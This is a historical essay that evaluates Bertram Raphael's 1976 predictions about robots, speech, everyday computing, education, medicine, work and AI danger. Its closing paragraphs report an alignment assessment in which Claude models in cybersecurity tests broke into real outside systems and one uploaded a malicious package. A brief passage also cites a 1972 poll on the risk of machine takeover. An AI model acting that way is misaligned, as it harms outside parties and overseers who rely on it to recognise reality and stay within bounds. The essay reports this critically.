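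Robots that ran errands in offices took decades to arrive. Kuipers and colleagues report that by November 2014 three "CoBots" at Carnegie Mellon had travelled 1,000 kilometres by themselves around the university's multi-floor buildings. Shakey probably never covered one kilometre in total. The CoBots had no arms and asked passers-by to press the elevator buttons, so Raphael was right to expect that robots would need some human help. But they could find their way around people and misplaced chairs, which he thought his improved Shakey would be unable to do.

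In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It followed instructions in ordinary English and had learned largely from recorded examples, whereas Shakey's programmers wrote each basic action by hand. It sometimes failed, for example with unfamiliar drawer handles. In October 2025 another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called NEO, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. When NEO did not know how to do a chore, a person could guide it remotely, so these buyers too would be getting a robot that relied on some human assistance.

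Raphael's estimate that an independent robot in a normal human environment was "at least several decades" away has therefore held up very well. The words "at least" make the estimate hard to refute however long such a robot takes, but one built in the 1980s would have proved him wrong, and Minsky had told *Life* to expect something far more impressive by 1978. The best candidate for an earlier success is the driverless taxi, which the company Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 44 years after the letter. Raphael also wrote that the robot would be "sentient". If he meant more than sensing and responding, nobody knows how to tell whether any robot is sentient in that sense.

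He expected less ambitious machines to keep improving. The letter mentions computer-controlled carts in hospitals and warehouses, and a prototype vehicle that might one day explore Mars. The first Mars rover landed in 1997, and Curiosity, a later rover, plans its routes with a descendant of A*, the method Raphael helped invent.

### The AI winter

Shakey's end was part of a wider loss of confidence in AI. In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical survey of the field for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's research. He saw value in practical automation and in using computers to study the brain, but very little in general-purpose robots. He argued that methods that worked on small problems would fail on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities grows explosively. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues debated the survey in print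 (*Lighthill Report*, 1973), but British funding fell sharply.

One casualty was Freddy, the Edinburgh robot of Donald Michie, who had written one of the replies. In the Creative Computing (1977) extract, Raphael describes how Freddy spread out a jumble of wooden parts so that it could see each one, then assembled a toy car and a toy boat. Lighthill's objection also applied to Shakey, and the painted baseboards and simple blocks are evidence for it.

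The American cuts had a different origin. ARPA had paid for Shakey from the start, and the proposal presented it as a reconnaissance machine. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart, part 1* (2018), Hart says this was "basically a cover story", because a defence project had to have a mission and the real aim was to combine all the branches of AI in one machine. But the proposal, reproduced in the web history *1967*, did set a goal for 1970 to 1980 of automata that could gather information in a hostile environment.

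Congress then began to ask what the military was getting for its money. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* points to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which tightened the requirement for defence research to show military relevance. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says that SRI's programme faced substantial criticism as its funder's expectations changed, despite its achievements in planning and vision. SRI's robot could not cope with moved furniture and was far from being able to do reconnaissance.

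However, ARPA moved much of this money to other parts of AI. Kuipers and colleagues describe a shift from robotics to speech understanding and knowledge-based systems, and SRI went on to work on both. Raphael was thus optimistic about speech, which had funding and a deadline, and pessimistic about robots just after their funding was lost. He may have judged each field on its merits, and the results support him in both cases. But funding also helps a forecast come true, and Harpy would probably not have existed in 1976 without five years of it.

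Accounts differ on when the AI winter occurred. A 2014 version of the Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates the two major winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93. It also lists ARPA's frustration with the Carnegie Mellon speech programme among several smaller episodes, so ARPA seems to have been less impressed with the programme than Reddy was. Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) places the "AI winter" after the big Japanese and American projects of the 1980s. On either dating, mobile robot research declined early. Shakey gave its final public demonstration in the summer of 1973, and by 1976 it was rusting and leaking an unidentified fluid in a corner of Raphael's office.

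Raphael did not foresee this decline in February 1972, when he was still listing research problems for the next few years, but it was under way by the time his book came out. According to the summary in *1967*, the book's history of Shakey reports that research on laboratory robots had "decreased markedly" since about 1971. The 1976 letter likewise attributes the end of Shakey mainly to funding and predicts slow progress and limited capabilities for robots "for a long time to come".

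He made no similar allowance in his forecasts for language and speech. Yet ARPA's speech programme ended in 1976 with no immediate successor on the same scale, which probably delayed the practical systems its organisers wanted. The downturn of the late 1980s also hurt the approach he favoured. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems such as diagnosing infections. Many companies found these programs expensive to maintain and unreliable outside their narrow subjects, a weakness Raphael had identified in restricted-domain systems in 1976.

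## Raphael on everyday computing, work and danger

### Computers for everyone

Until the mid-1970s, most people who used computers were experts in fields such as engineering, physics and banking, and they usually had help from trained specialists. In the September part of the Computers and People extract, Raphael wrote that this was changing. Computers would become "almost as readily available as typewriters or telephones", and doctors, lawyers, schoolchildren and housewives would use them directly. He gave no date, but 1995 is a fair time to check the forecast because it is roughly the end of the period his book covers.

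Raphael was right that computers would become common, but his timing was a little early. The first popular home computers went on sale in 1977. According to US Census Bureau surveys, about 23% of American households had a computer in 1993 and 37% in 1997, while well over 90% had a telephone. The comparison with typewriters holds up better, since nearly half of American workers used a computer at work by 1993. Computers became as common as telephones only in the 2010s, when most people's phones were smartphones.

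Raphael reasoned that if people from all walks of life had computers, they would need some way of telling the machines what to do. They could all learn to program, as they learn reading and arithmetic, but he thought the effort would keep them from taking full advantage of the machines. He suggested that it might be better to teach computers human languages.

An article in the same issue gives an idea of how far off this was. Berkeley, the editor, and three colleagues described GENIE, a system that turned instructions in "ordinary natural language" into programs in FORTRAN, COBOL and other programming languages. They expected that many people would no longer need to learn such languages. But their example, a program for calculating wages, included instructions like "ITEM 5 MINUS ITEM 2 IS ITEM 6", which is not how a manager talks to a clerk.

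Raphael left out a third possibility, that most people would use programs somebody else had written, without programming computers or talking to them. Anyone who types a letter on a word processor or clicks on a folder icon does this. Such programs allowed computers to spread for decades without understanding English. Douglas Engelbart's group, also at SRI, had demonstrated the mouse and on-screen editing in 1968.

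Raphael's preferred solution eventually arrived. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, mostly by typing or speaking in their own language, and people who had never learned to program could ask an assistant to write a program for them.

### Education, medicine and science

In the Creative Computing extract, Raphael lists "valuable new roles in the service of society" for computers. Students could watch the laws of physics at work on a screen, learn mathematical principles by designing algorithms and hold tutorial conversations with a machine. Psychologists could use computer models to learn how the mind works. In medicine, computers could simulate bodily processes, and store and deduce facts about diseases, drugs and treatments. In industry, they could schedule office work and direct factory inspection and assembly. Scientists and mathematicians were already beginning to use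 them as "intelligent assistants" to simplify equations, analyse chemical compounds and check simple programs.

Nearly all of this has happened, but Raphael mostly wrote that computers *can* do these things and gave no dates, so the list was unlikely to be wrong.

Some people close to Raphael were more specific. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, asked AI experts when various imaginary products would exist as prototypes, when they would be available commercially, and whether their effects were likely and desirable. Two of the four researchers, Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum, worked in Raphael's AI Center. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's answers and can then revise their own.

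The four described the results to engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). Forty-one experts took part, each spending about five hours on the three rounds. The researchers asked the experts to rate their own expertise but suspected that real experts rated themselves too low and novices too high, which would have given the best-informed answers less weight.

The study predicted prototypes of automatic identification by voice, face or fingerprint in the late 1970s. It predicted automatic diagnosis and a machine that could learn a new game the way a person does in about 1980, and a robot tutor nearly as good as a human teacher in the early 1980s. Fingerprints were roughly on schedule. The October 1976 issue of Computers and People reported that a company called Calspan had demonstrated the first fully automatic system for classifying them. But AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing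 against itself, appeared only in 2017, and nothing came close to the robot tutor until the language models of the 2020s. The researchers had noticed a tendency to overestimate what was possible in the near future and underestimate the longer term.

The tutorial conversations that Raphael imagined are now easy to have, but they do not always help students learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another used a version that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with students who practised without AI, the first group scored 48% higher during practice and the second group 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The first group scored 17% lower than the students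 who had practised without it, and the second group scored about the same as those students.

The wider evidence is limited. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Raphael was right that computers would offer a new way to teach, though he gave no evidence that students would learn more from it.

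In medicine, a program that deduced facts about diseases and treatments already existed. MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, suggested antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind test in 1979, specialists judged 65% of its treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. But hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, partly because a doctor had to spend about half an hour typing answers to its questions.

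Newer systems fit more easily into a doctor's work. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported on a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those who worked in the usual way, and read 44% fewer scans. The AI helped by reading images, which Raphael discussed at length but did not list under medicine.

Raphael's forecast for science was, if anything, too modest. His example of chemical analysis probably refers to DENDRAL, another Stanford program, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Such a program handled one step of a chemist's work, whereas the AI that proved VP ≠ VNP did most of the work itself.

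### Work

Raphael wrote little about work in the texts we have. He thought computers in offices and factories could "increase productivity and improve the quality of the goods produced". In his letter to Computers and People, he wrote that industrial robot arms were beginning to take over "dangerous or unpleasant jobs in factories". He did not say what would happen to the workers who had been doing them, though he may have elsewhere in the book.

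The Delphi researchers wrote in IEEE Spectrum that industrial robots might displace production workers, which they called a potentially serious economic and social problem. They also thought that automatic order-takers would probably put some people out of work, and that a typewriter that took dictation might displace secretaries. Raphael must have known of these worries, since two of the researchers worked for him. But manufacturers were helping to pay for SRI's work on industrial robots, so he had good reason to talk about productivity instead.

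Raphael was right that robots would take over dangerous work. In *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (2022), Rania Gihleb and colleagues found that robots reduced workplace injuries in the United States. But Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that each additional robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

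Raphael's colleague Nilsson addressed this directly in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984). He expected AI to reduce the need for human labour drastically and thought we should welcome this, because most people would rather do something other than their present jobs. He thought people feared it because most of them depend on a job for their income, and many also for their sense of worth. Nilsson concluded that society would need other ways to distribute income. His argument goes further than anything in Raphael's extracts, but it also makes the good outcome depend on political decisions that AI researchers do not control.

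So far the evidence on AI and employment is mixed. Most studies have looked at young people, because employers who need fewer staff can simply stop hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement...* (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number employed had not discernibly fallen. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

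The jobs most exposed to AI include programming and customer service. Few people would call programming dangerous, and many want to do it. Raphael's phrase describes the factory robots of 1976 well, but it is a poor guide to which jobs AI affects fifty years later.

### Danger

Raphael once held a long typed conversation with ELIZA, the imitation psychiatrist, to get an example for his book, and he reproduced it in the October extract in Computers and People. When the program asked whether computers worried him, he replied "Not at all. I think they can be very useful." He was testing a program he thought little of, so this is hardly a considered statement, but it fits the rest of what he wrote. In the extracts, he comes closest to describing a danger when he remarks that society was becoming more dependent on computers for bookkeeping, and he moves straight on to the benefits. He may say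 more in the book's closing chapter.

Other people were discussing these dangers at the time. The September issue of Computers and People also had an article on how people could use electronic money transfers to invade others' privacy. The harshest critic of AI in 1976 was Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA.

Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out that year from W. H. Freeman, which also published Raphael's book. ELIZA had alarmed him. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues had proposed that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. (Colby also wrote the simulation of a paranoid patient that Raphael praised in his chapter.)

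Weizenbaum granted that a computer might make legal or psychiatric decisions, but argued that people ought not to give it such tasks. Because a machine has no human body or childhood, he thought any intelligence it acquired would be alien to human concerns. He ruled out replacing people with computers in work that calls for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

Weizenbaum also objected to projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, and gave speech research as his example. Raphael looked forward to talking to computers by telephone, but Weizenbaum feared that governments would use the same technology to monitor calls. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency was doing this, using speech recognition to make recorded conversations searchable.

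Weizenbaum's book provoked strong reactions among AI researchers. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a hostile review and collected other people's comments. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) told him in a message, *Weizenbaum book*, that he had just sent his own review to *The New York Times*. McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent. He replied that using a program as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could achieve this. Weizenbaum protested that McCarthy had misread him, and that his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether scientific or religious, is enough.

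Bruce Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was much milder. Buchanan had worked on both DENDRAL and MYCIN, but he thought that even readers the book did not alarm could benefit from its "challenge to sharpen our moral criteria".

Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed about whether it matters who makes a decision if the result is good. McCarthy thought it did not, and good results may now be within reach. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth reported a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, in which symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. The researchers compared them with people on a waiting list, so the trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist. A waiting list is the right comparison, though, for someone who would otherwise get no treatment. The trial would not have satisfied Weizenbaum,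 who objected to such programs even if they worked. His argument is stronger for judges than for therapists, because defendants cannot opt out of a sentence the way patients can stop using a chatbot.

The Delphi researchers worried about more ordinary harms. In IEEE Spectrum they suggested that machines offering conversation and companionship might reduce people's contact with each other, that fewer people might make the important decisions, and that governments might use the technology to monitor citizens. They warned that some mobile robots were already fast and powerful enough to injure people. They proposed a review board, like those in medicine, that could set standards and recommend laws. Governments did not begin to set up institutes to test advanced AI until 2023.

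Minsky, who talked of incalculable powers in *Life*, was not the only expert to take the possibility of a machine takeover seriously. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Almost all of the scientists, including many who were worried about a takeover, expected human-level machines to be more than twenty years away.

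A machine could also do harm without being hostile or especially intelligent. It alarmed Weizenbaum that a computer does exactly what its program specifies, a point Raphael had conceded to Lovelace. In Time's *The Age of Miracle Chips*, Weizenbaum warned that what you tell a computer to do may be "much different from what you had in mind". He said that computers are literal-minded and exercise no judgment, so a military computer with a mistaken program might fire missiles in the wrong direction.

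Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four modern incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

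The testers asked for one thing and got another, which is the kind of mistake Weizenbaum had in mind. But he was describing machines with no judgment, while the Claude models misjudged evidence that should have made them stop.
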